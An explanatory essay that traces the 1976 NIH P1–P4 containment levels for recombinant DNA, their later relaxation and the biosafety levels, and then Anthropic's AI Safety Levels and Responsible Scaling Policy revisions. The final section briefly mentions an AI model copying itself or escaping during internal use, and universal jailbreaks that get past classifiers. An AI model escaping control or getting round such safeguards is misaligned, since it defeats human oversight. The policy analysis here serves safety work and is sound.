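# The P1–P4 laboratory containment levels as a precedent for AI safety levels

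## What were the P1–P4 levels, and how was an experiment assigned to one?

P1, P2, P3 and P4 were the four levels of laboratory containment that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set in June 1976 for experiments with recombinant DNA. P1 was an ordinary laboratory run with ordinary care, and P4 was a sealed facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. NIH ranked experiments by the harm they might conceivably do and assigned a level to each kind. The scheme contributed to the biosafety levels that laboratories use today. The AI company Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on those biosafety levels in 2023. Its policy doesn't cite the P levels, so they are a precedent only in that they resemble the AI levels and helped shape the biosafety levels.

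Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources outside a cell and then copying the result inside a living host. The researcher starts with a small carrier DNA called the vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a loop of DNA that a bacterium carries alongside its chromosome). One enzyme cuts open the vector and cuts another organism's DNA into fragments with matching ends. The pieces join in a test tube, and the researcher puts the joined molecule into the host cell, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own every time it divides. Researchers had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* this way, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). The foreign part is small, at one gene or less in a bacterium that already has thousands, according to Talbot's *Development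 of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Scientists doing these experiments were the first to raise concerns about them in public. At a conference on nucleic acids in July 1973, attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which formed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, the committee asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a bacterial plasmid. The committee asked them only to weigh carefully a third kind, joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

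The letter had no legal force and some scientists protested, but everyone kept to the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. It had 155 participants, 21 of them from the press. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes how the organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and how the participants argued over it section by section in the final session and voted on the amended propositions by show of hands. There were objections to the risk assessments, but none to the main recommendation that most of the research could go ahead under safeguards.

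The published version is Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central rule is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, so any scale of risks needs "a commensurate scale of containment". The organisers wrote that estimating the risks "will be difficult and intuitive at first", so their second rule was that protection should start high and change as evidence and methods improve.

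The statement set out four types of containment and named each after the risk it was meant for:

- **Minimal risk** called for the habits of a clinical laboratory: no eating, drinking or smoking, laboratory coats, plugged or mechanical pipettes, prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk** added a ban on pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and biological safety cabinets (ventilated enclosures) for any procedure likely to throw droplets into the air.
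- **Moderate risk** added gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and air pressure below that of the surroundings, so that air leaks in and not out. It also required hosts and vectors with an "appreciably impaired" ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- **High risk** meant an isolated suite with air locks, changes of clothing, showers, and treatment of all outgoing air and waste, together with hosts and vectors that had passed rigorous tests.

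The conference wanted nobody to do three kinds of experiment with the hosts and facilities then available: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres carrying recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

### What NIH changed

The labels P1 to P4 came from NIH, not from the Asilomar statement. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after the Asilomar conference and spent the rest of 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. A subcommittee wrote a first draft, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole. Most of the critics who then wrote in complained that the revision was too lax, and a second subcommittee produced another version. In December the committee compared all three texts and voted on them item by item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, took further advice, some of it at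 a public meeting, and issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged when it announced them. They were binding on NIH's own laboratories and on everyone who worked on NIH grants or contracts, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

NIH also separated physical from biological containment. Asilomar's two upper grades had each combined a type of laboratory with a type of weakened microbe. The RAC instead assigned every permitted experiment a level on each of two scales, physical containment (P1 to P4) and biological containment (EK1 to EK3). It stopped at four physical levels because, it said, too little was known about the hazards to justify finer steps. By comparison, a manual at the time from the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, listed 31 combinations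 of precautions.

### The four physical levels

**P1** needed no special engineering. Staff worked on open benches in a room off an ordinary corridor, and the public could walk in. They kept the doors shut during experiments, wiped down surfaces daily and decontaminated waste. The supervisor decided whether they wore lab coats. They could pipette by mouth if the pipette had a cotton plug. Talbot compares P1 to the diagnostic laboratory that every hospital has.

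**P2** used much the same room as P1 but had stricter rules. Workers could no longer pipette by mouth or eat in the lab, and they had to wear lab coats, which were not allowed in the lunch room. Only people who knew of the possible hazard could enter during work. The building needed an autoclave, a pressurised steam steriliser. Blenders, shakers and other machines that release a lot of droplets had to run inside a safety cabinet or similar enclosure, but the rest of the work stayed on the bench.

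Some commentators asked why these two levels should be separate. Fredrickson kept them apart because he thought a merged level would be too strict for some experiments and might lower the standard for others.

**P3** added requirements for the building itself. Controlled corridors, air locks or locker rooms separated the laboratory from public areas. Air flowed inward from the corridor, and the exhaust went outdoors without recirculating. Workers had to handle open vessels of recombinant organisms in cabinets, not on the bench. They wore gloves and solid-front gowns, since the Guidelines ruled out coats that button down the front. Talbot compared the whole laboratory to a giant hood. Institutions that could not rebuild their ventilation could instead do P3 work inside a closed cabinet fitted with gloves.

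**P4** required a separate building, or a completely isolated zone within one. Builders had to seal the walls, floors and ceilings around every pipe and cable. Supplies came in by air lock, and waste went out through double-door autoclaves. The facility sterilised its liquid effluent and decontaminated its exhaust air. Scientists did experiments in gas-tight cabinets, reaching in through glove ports. Staff changed into a full set of laboratory clothing, including underwear, and showered every time they left. Few such facilities existed, and Fredrickson was looking into ways for scientists to share NIH's own.

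Microbiologists had already developed the equipment for work with known pathogens, and the four levels roughly matched the CDC's existing classes of disease agents. NIH applied these established precautions to organisms with no track record.

### The three biological levels

Physical barriers can fail and people make mistakes, so the second scale dealt with what would happen to an organism that escaped. Biological containment meant choosing a host and vector that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Nearly all the detail concerned *E. coli* K-12, a bacterial strain that laboratories had grown for decades. Many critics were alarmed because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. K-12 does not usually colonize the gut, but it can pass through alive and might transfer its plasmid to a bacterium that does.

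**EK1** used K-12 in its existing form, with existing vectors that do not readily spread. The plasmids had to be unable to promote their own transfer between bacteria. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute and one of Asilomar's organisers, explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that such a plasmid can move only if the cell first picks up a second, mobile plasmid. This sequence of events is so rare, she writes, that laboratory tests under lifelike conditions usually fail to detect it. The RAC judged EK1 a moderate barrier.

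**EK2** required geneticists to deliberately weaken the host or the plasmid. They might make the host depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, make it sensitive to bile, or alter the plasmid so that it failed at body temperature. Outside specially designed laboratory conditions, a genetic marker carried on the vector could not survive at a frequency above one in 100 million (Singer 1977, *Testimony/California State Legislature*). Laboratory data had to show this, and NIH had to certify each combination of host and vector before it counted as EK2. The strain x1776, paired with either of two plasmids, was one of the first to be certified.

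**EK3** was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one.

The figure of one in 10⁸ was less exact than it looks, because Fredrickson conceded that the RAC still had to settle what "survival" meant at a given temperature or in a given growth medium. He also recognized that bacteria weak enough to meet the requirement might not grow well enough in the laboratory to be useful.

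### Reading off a pair of levels

To place an experiment, a scientist first checked that it was not on the forbidden list, then identified the host and vector, the source of the foreign DNA, and finally whether that DNA was a random mixture of fragments or one purified piece. Experiments with random mixtures, called "shotgun" experiments, ranked higher because nobody knew which genes the mixtures contained. The Guidelines then specified both a P level and an EK level.

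For shotgun experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the tables in Singer's summary give these pairs:

| Source of the DNA fragments | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primate | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Bird | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrate | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless bacterium that exchanges genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

The bottom row is the easiest to defend. If two bacteria already exchange genes in the wild, an experiment that joins their DNA probably makes nothing that has not already occurred in nature, so the ordinary precautions for the more dangerous of the two are enough. For bacteria that do not naturally exchange genes with *E. coli*, the combination might be new, so the RAC set a higher minimum of P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1.

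The upper rows are based on how closely the source of the DNA is related to humans. Fredrickson's decision gave two main reasons for this. The first was that the bacterium might make the protein encoded by the foreign gene. A protein similar to a human hormone or enzyme would be the most likely to affect the human body, and his example was a stray bacterium that produced insulin. This was largely conjecture, because hardly anyone had yet shown a gene from a complex organism working properly in a bacterium. The second reason, which he called more concrete, was contamination by viruses. Primate tissue may harbour viruses that can grow in human cells, and a shotgun experiment would copy their DNA along with everything else. Primate embryos and germ cells are less likely to carry such viruses, so DNA from them needed only P3 with EK2.

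David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist on the RAC, argued that the more closely foreign DNA resembles human DNA, the more likely it is to insert itself into a human chromosome. The known resemblance was considerable for other primates, much lower for other mammals, lower still but detectable for birds, and not significant for cold-blooded vertebrates. He therefore argued for less containment for DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, and the committee voted eight to four to relax the level for their embryonic and germ-cell DNA to P2 with EK1.

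The RAC knew that voting was an odd way to settle a question of fact. In the introduction to the Guidelines, which NIH reprinted in full, its members wrote that for the present the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". The committee had reasons for the order of the rows, but the exact level of each was a judgment.

The primate row also shows that the two scales could be traded against each other. A laboratory could use either a P3 room with a better-proven microbe (EK3) or a P4 room with an EK2 microbe. The same one-for-one exchange appears for animal viruses, plant viruses and unrelated bacteria. Each barrier backs up the other, so strengthening one can make up for weakness in the other. But the exchange rate was a convention, because the EK2 limit was a measured survival rate, while the P levels were lists of equipment and practices with no matching figure for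 how much escaped from a room. In practice, experiments in the primate row had to go to one of the few P4 facilities because no EK3 system had been certified.

The containment required for an experiment could fall. If the scientist purified the bird fragment to 99 per cent before joining it to the vector, and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once a clone (a population of identical cells carrying one known fragment) had been thoroughly characterised and looked free of harmful genes, P2 with EK1 was enough if the funding agency approved. The RAC admitted that "characterised" and "free of harmful genes" were vague.

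The scientist first assessed which containment levels the experiment needed and put that assessment in the grant application. A biohazard committee at the university certified the facilities and training. The NIH panel that judged the proposal's scientific merit also checked the proposed levels independently. Disagreements they could not resolve went to the RAC or to NIH's recombinant DNA office.

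### Experiments forbidden at any level

Six classes of experiment were not assigned a pair of levels. Singer grants that P4 and a strong biological barrier could probably have contained them, but the RAC deferred them because the harm from a containment failure, though unlikely, might be severe. British rules of the same year, by Singer's account, prohibited nothing outright.

The first class covered DNA from the more dangerous pathogens (the CDC's classes 3 to 5, which included smallpox, yellow fever and Lassa virus) and from moderate-risk animal tumour viruses. The second was the deliberate cloning of genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum and diphtheria toxins and snake and insect venoms. Scientists could not use recombinant DNA from plant pathogens in ways likely to make a disease more virulent or widen the range of plants it attacks. They also could not give a microbe resistance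 to a drug if the microbe was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise the drug's use in medicine or farming. The 10-litre limit on cultures containing DNA known to make harmful products carried over from Asilomar, though the RAC could grant exceptions to this limit for work of direct benefit to society.

The last prohibition was on deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. The RAC's draft had allowed release after controlled tests that left no reasonable doubt of safety. One RAC member, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, wanted the tests spelled out and some form of review before any release. Fredrickson banned release altogether for the time being. He doubted that anyone would soon have an organism that everybody agreed was worth releasing, and said NIH could change the rule when the benefits, particularly for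 agriculture, were near.

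## What happened to the levels after 1976?

The P levels kept their original form for only two and a half years. NIH began to lower the requirements in December 1978, and by July 1981 it had exempted work in *E. coli* K-12, the most widely used host, from the Guidelines. The four laboratory levels lasted longer than the rules for assigning experiments to them, and are still used in modified form as today's biosafety levels.

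### Who applied the rules, and to whom

Scientists proposed the containment for their own experiments, and local biosafety committees reviewed their proposals. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described the system in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Each committee needed at least five members. A fifth of them had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members could not review projects in which they were involved or had a financial stake.

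The RAC met about four times a year to advise NIH's director, who made the decisions. Before an important one, such as changing a containment level or certifying a new host and vector, he had to consult the RAC and give the public 30 days to comment. The RAC began as a group of 14 scientists. Talbot recounts that NIH added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976 and enlarged the committee to 25 in 1978, with at least six members versed in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Expert review sometimes mattered a good deal. One applicant did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, and the proposal failed after a RAC member who knew the species pointed this out.

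NIH could punish violations only by cutting funding, either for the offending project or for every project at the institution. By 1981 the Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such research, regardless of who paid for the experiment. Other federal agencies adopted the rules for the research they funded. The Guidelines still did not cover companies that took no NIH money.

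Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of them meant to close this gap, but none reached the floor of either house. Some cities and states acted on their own. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with a few added restrictions.

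In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, that the Guidelines should also bind institutions without NIH funding. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Joseph Califano, continued with a voluntary scheme, which NIH added to the Guidelines in January 1980. Under the scheme, a company could register its experiments and have NIH check the membership of its biosafety committee while keeping its trade secrets confidential. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees.

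Companies had reasons to comply, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A court would probably treat the Guidelines as the standard of care if someone sued, and bad behaviour might revive the bills in Congress. The rules for large-scale work also resembled what drug makers already did to keep their products free of contamination. But NIH could not penalise a company that broke the rules, and newer companies that had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable might be tempted to take shortcuts. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to approve projects over which it had no authority.

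### The insulin experiment at San Francisco

The best-documented breach came within a year of the Guidelines. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved pBR322, a new plasmid designed at the University of California, San Francisco. The rules also required NIH's director to certify it, and he was waiting for more data. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, heard of the approval by telephone and took it for permission. He used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

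Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, reconstructs what followed. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid, almost a month before he confirmed that he had the gene. On 19 March, after his department's chairman had spoken to NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again in a plasmid that NIH had certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* reported the breach on 30 September, and Senate hearings followed in November. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. A federal judge in a later patent case questioned how thorough the investigations were, but that ruling was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

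Nobody was in danger. Data available in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems then available, and NIH certified it in July. The plasmid that Ullrich used the second time, with permission, was less safe than pBR322. The episode reflected worse on enforcement than on safety, because NIH's deputy director had heard of the problem in March and the public learned of it from a journalist.

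NIH did sanction Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980. NIH ended several of his grants and, for three years, made him attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. His violation of the rules protecting human subjects was more serious than his violation of the recombinant DNA guidelines.

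The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations by 1981, none of which threatened health. It concluded little from the low number, which could mean either that scientists obeyed the rules or that nobody was finding the violations. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 thought it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the younger researchers.

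### New evidence about the risk

The 1976 levels rested on scientists' judgment, as NIH conceded, and so did the first major reassessment. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider the hazards of *E. coli* K-12. According to Talbot's summary, they agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. The workshop pooled what experts knew about infection rather than running an experiment. Their consensus was about K-12, so the worry that plasmids could pass to other gut bacteria remained.

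One group tried to establish x1776, an early certified EK2 strain, in rats and mice raised without gut bacteria, where it would face no competition. Every attempt failed, and for up to two months afterwards the researchers could not grow the strain from the animals' faeces or tissues. This was reassuring about x1776, which had been deliberately weakened, but it provided much less evidence about ordinary K-12, the host in EK1 work.

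In experiments published in 1979, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH tested one of the original fears, that a gut bacterium might carry a tumour virus into an animal. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice, into *E. coli* K-12, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals. Some recombinant DNA containing two copies joined end to end did cause infection when the researchers injected it, though far less readily than the virus itself.

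Supporters of looser rules emphasised the failures to infect, while critics pointed to the exceptions. The experiment involved one virus in one species, so it could not show what would happen if a gut bacterium made a hormone or a toxin. Other NIH-sponsored studies were less comforting. Stuart Levy found that disabled strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than predicted, and *E. coli* lasted longer than expected in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. Survival is only one step towards harm, but the EK2 standard was based on the assumption that these organisms would survive very poorly.

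### The relaxations of 1978 to 1982

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces the revisions for Congress. The main ones were these:

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment levels generally, exempted the least hazardous classes of experiment, and set up a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments and let many investigators notify only their local committee |
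| November 1980 | Lowered physical containment for more hosts and ended federal review of experiments with a level already specified |
| July 1981 | Exempted research in K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Reissued the rules in a simpler form, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1976, a shotgun experiment with primate DNA in K-12 needed, in practice, a P4 facility. Five years later, the K-12 exemption took such work out of the Guidelines. About 80 per cent of all studies used K-12 as the host, so the exemption removed most of the field from the scheme.

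Even before that exemption, about 85 per cent of permitted experiments could run at the lowest physical and biological levels, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1976 both the local committee and NIH's recombinant DNA office had to review every permitted experiment before it began, but after November 1980 about 97 per cent needed no federal registration or review. According to a later National Academies account, nearly 90 per cent of experiments were exempt from the Guidelines.

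The rules nearly became voluntary. In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee published a version of that plan for comment in December. Susan Gottesman, who had chaired a working group on the question, proposed an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for NIH-funded institutions, and in February 1982 the RAC chose hers by 17 votes to 3.

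### Two accounts of the relaxation

Talbot and Johnson present the changes largely as the correction of an overestimate, and later experience supports this view. One scientist quoted by the National Academies counted between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments worldwide without an illness, and in the 1990s Cook-Deegan concluded that the feared hazards had not proved substantial. The strict early rules also delayed some work. Two European groups gained a head start of about a year while American rules forbade cloning the hepatitis B virus, and some drug companies had to wait for better containment facilities. Still, many of the harmless experiments took place under containment, and the experiments that worried people most did not take place for some years, so the absence of illness is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the rules.

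Critics complained that NIH loosened the rules before it had the evidence. The dates partly support them. NIH made its first large reduction in December 1978 but did not settle its plan for assessing the risks until September 1979. That month the RAC voted to exempt K-12, although NIH's revision the following January did not exempt it fully. One RAC member protested that the risk studies so far were evidence against exemption, that scientists were running an organised letter-writing campaign, and that every exemption brought demands for another. The same member objected to a plan to clone pieces of foot-and-mouth disease virus in a high-containment laboratory at Plum Island, New York, and send them to Genentech's P2 laboratory near San Francisco, mainly so that its scientists would not have to travel.

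The critics have the stronger argument about procedure, because the decision to lower the levels relied heavily on expert opinion where it was supposed to rely on experiments. But the high levels had also been based on opinion, and little evidence has emerged since then that routine cloning in E. coli K-12 belonged at P4.

### From P1–P4 to the biosafety levels

The biosafety levels derived partly from the P levels, which in turn had precedents besides the CDC's classes of disease agents. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) notes that tumour viruses were under mandatory federal safety standards by 1970. The National Cancer Institute set three levels of containment for research on these viruses.

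In the version of the NIH Guidelines current in 2002, *Appendix G. Physical Containment* attributes its four levels to "existing approaches to containment of pathogenic organisms" and roughly equates the cancer institute's three levels with its own top three. Talbot still called the NIH levels P1 to P4 in 1983, but by 2002 they had become BL1 to BL4.

In 1984 the CDC and NIH published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which sets out BSL-1 to BSL-4 for work with infectious agents generally. Later editions name the CDC classes, the cancer institute's standards and the NIH Guidelines as forerunners. The NIH Guidelines contributed a detailed description of four ascending levels of laboratory, with criteria for deciding which experiments belonged in each.

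Much of the 1976 scheme is recognisable in *Appendix G*. BL3 workers still wear solid-front or wrap-around clothing and may not handle open vessels on the bench. Laboratories can still trade physical containment against biological containment. They may do BL3 work with BL2 equipment if the host and vector are one step safer than the rules require. Some details became stricter, such as BL1's ban on pipetting by mouth, which P1 had allowed.

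### How laboratories assign levels now

Biologists now use two scales that are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank agents by their biological properties, such as how severe a disease they cause and whether treatments exist, while biosafety levels rank the laboratory and its practices. The risk group is a starting point for choosing the biosafety level, and the manual recommends minimum levels for many known agents. Investigators and their committees then consider the work itself. Generating droplets, using needles or growing large cultures can raise the risk, and weakening the agent can lower it.

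The NIH Guidelines still govern recombinant work at institutions that receive NIH money for it. Cloning genes for highly potent toxins and giving microbes new drug resistance that could compromise treatment were both forbidden in 1976, but are now allowed with approval from NIH and the local committee. Cultures of more than 10 litres need only the local committee's approval, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 remains exempt. NIH (2024) revised the Guidelines, effective 30 September 2024, to clarify the minimum containment for organisms with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would.

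NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes to replace the Guidelines. The draft policy would extend the rules from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. Comments closed on 19 October. Under the draft, NIH itself would approve containment for new or emerging agents with no listed risk group or recommended level. It would also decide first-time requests to handle agents from the two highest risk groups at a lower containment level than usual. Full local committees would review most other work with significant hazards, and one member or a small subgroup could approve safer work.

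Each experiment would need its own risk assessment. For an organism assembled from several sources, investigators would first assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host, then consider whether the combination might be more dangerous than its parts. NIH also asked for comments on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for genetically modified agents. NIH would still enforce the rules through funding, so compliance would remain voluntary for institutions with no NIH money.

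## What did AI safety levels take from biosafety levels, and what has become of them?

Anthropic borrowed the idea of ranked levels, with stricter safeguards for greater hazards, from the biosafety levels. It kept this system for less than two and a half years. Since February 2026, its policy has used the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) only for safeguards already in place, and it no longer defines higher levels in advance.

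### The ladder of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

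| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, filters, a published description of the model |
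| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive even for states | Strong barriers to misuse; no release until expert attackers have tested it and found no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 | To be settled before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be settled | To be settled |
| ASL-5+ | Left open | Left open | Left open |

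Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. The first was to make a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic's first concern here was biological weapons. The second was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined these early signs as succeeding on half of a set of test tasks. An ability also counted if someone could bring it out with further work that cost less than 1 per cent as much as training the model.

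The table has two columns of safeguards because the policy distinguished two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from people, including the company's own staff, using a model. Containment risks come from merely possessing one, since someone might steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the model might escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore needed the containment measures in place before training a model or continuing to train it, and the deployment measures before releasing it.

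Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them. When it announced the policy, it argued that this promise gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to build the next model. It hoped that rivals would adopt the same rule. Anthropic also promised to write the tests for each higher level before training any model at the level below, such as the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, because the upper levels described systems that nobody had yet built.

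The required level could also fall. A footnote allowed Anthropic to move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic could not lower a model's level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It thought this argument would start a race to the bottom.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

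In the first policy, "ASL" mainly meant a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also applied the term to models, as in "an ASL-3 model". From version 2.0, of October 2024, "ASL" referred only to safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds set out which abilities required stronger ones. Biologists similarly distinguish a germ's risk group from a laboratory's biosafety level. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 change let the company aim safeguards at particular abilities instead of broad classes of model.

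Version 2.0 also gave up some precise rules. Early signs of self-copying became a checkpoint that prompted more tests and no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, because Anthropic had decided that such modest abilities did not require that level. The longest interval between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped a required sixfold margin between a tested model and the next threshold, saying that nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

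The company had struggled to follow its own rules in the first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had endangered anyone and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

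In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to dangerous in biology but far from it in automating research, which leaves no single next level to define. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds every time it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog presents this as avoiding needless complexity, but the change also undermined the idea of a single scale of levels, which only makes sense if the various dangers rise roughly together.

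### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that earlier models could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help.

Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0 of the policy, reported that its later models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It therefore could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies are finished.

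The ASL-3 deployment safeguards are mainly meant to stop attackers with fairly modest money and skill. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also employs people to attack the safeguards, pays outsiders who find ways round them, and gathers intelligence on would-be attackers.

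Other ASL-3 measures protect the model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access to them and to allow only approved software on staff computers. Its security team would also plant files of fake weights to catch intruders.

In the same month as the activation, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a hostile state. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable for this threat, but the company eased the standard shortly before it had to meet it, and did not need any outside body's approval.

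Anthropic counts ASL-3 among the policy's successes. It says the requirement led it to develop better classifiers and that it could meet the whole standard at reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining higher levels

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February, lists capability thresholds in place of future ASLs. For each threshold, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known type of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that neither use nor theft of the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy leaves open how the developer achieves this.

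These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone. It makes more modest commitments to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

Anthropic gave several reasons, and they do not all support the same change. Two concern the levels themselves. First, it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and not only in biology. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. Second, it had found lists of required controls too rigid for abilities that no model yet had. These are good reasons to ask developers for an argument instead of a checklist, but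 they do not justify a company in dropping its promise to pause when it has no good argument.

The case for dropping that promise depends on what other companies and governments do. One company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the higher levels required. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting that standard "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models reached this point, but they had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the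 policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic says that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that it chose not to because this would have defeated the purpose.

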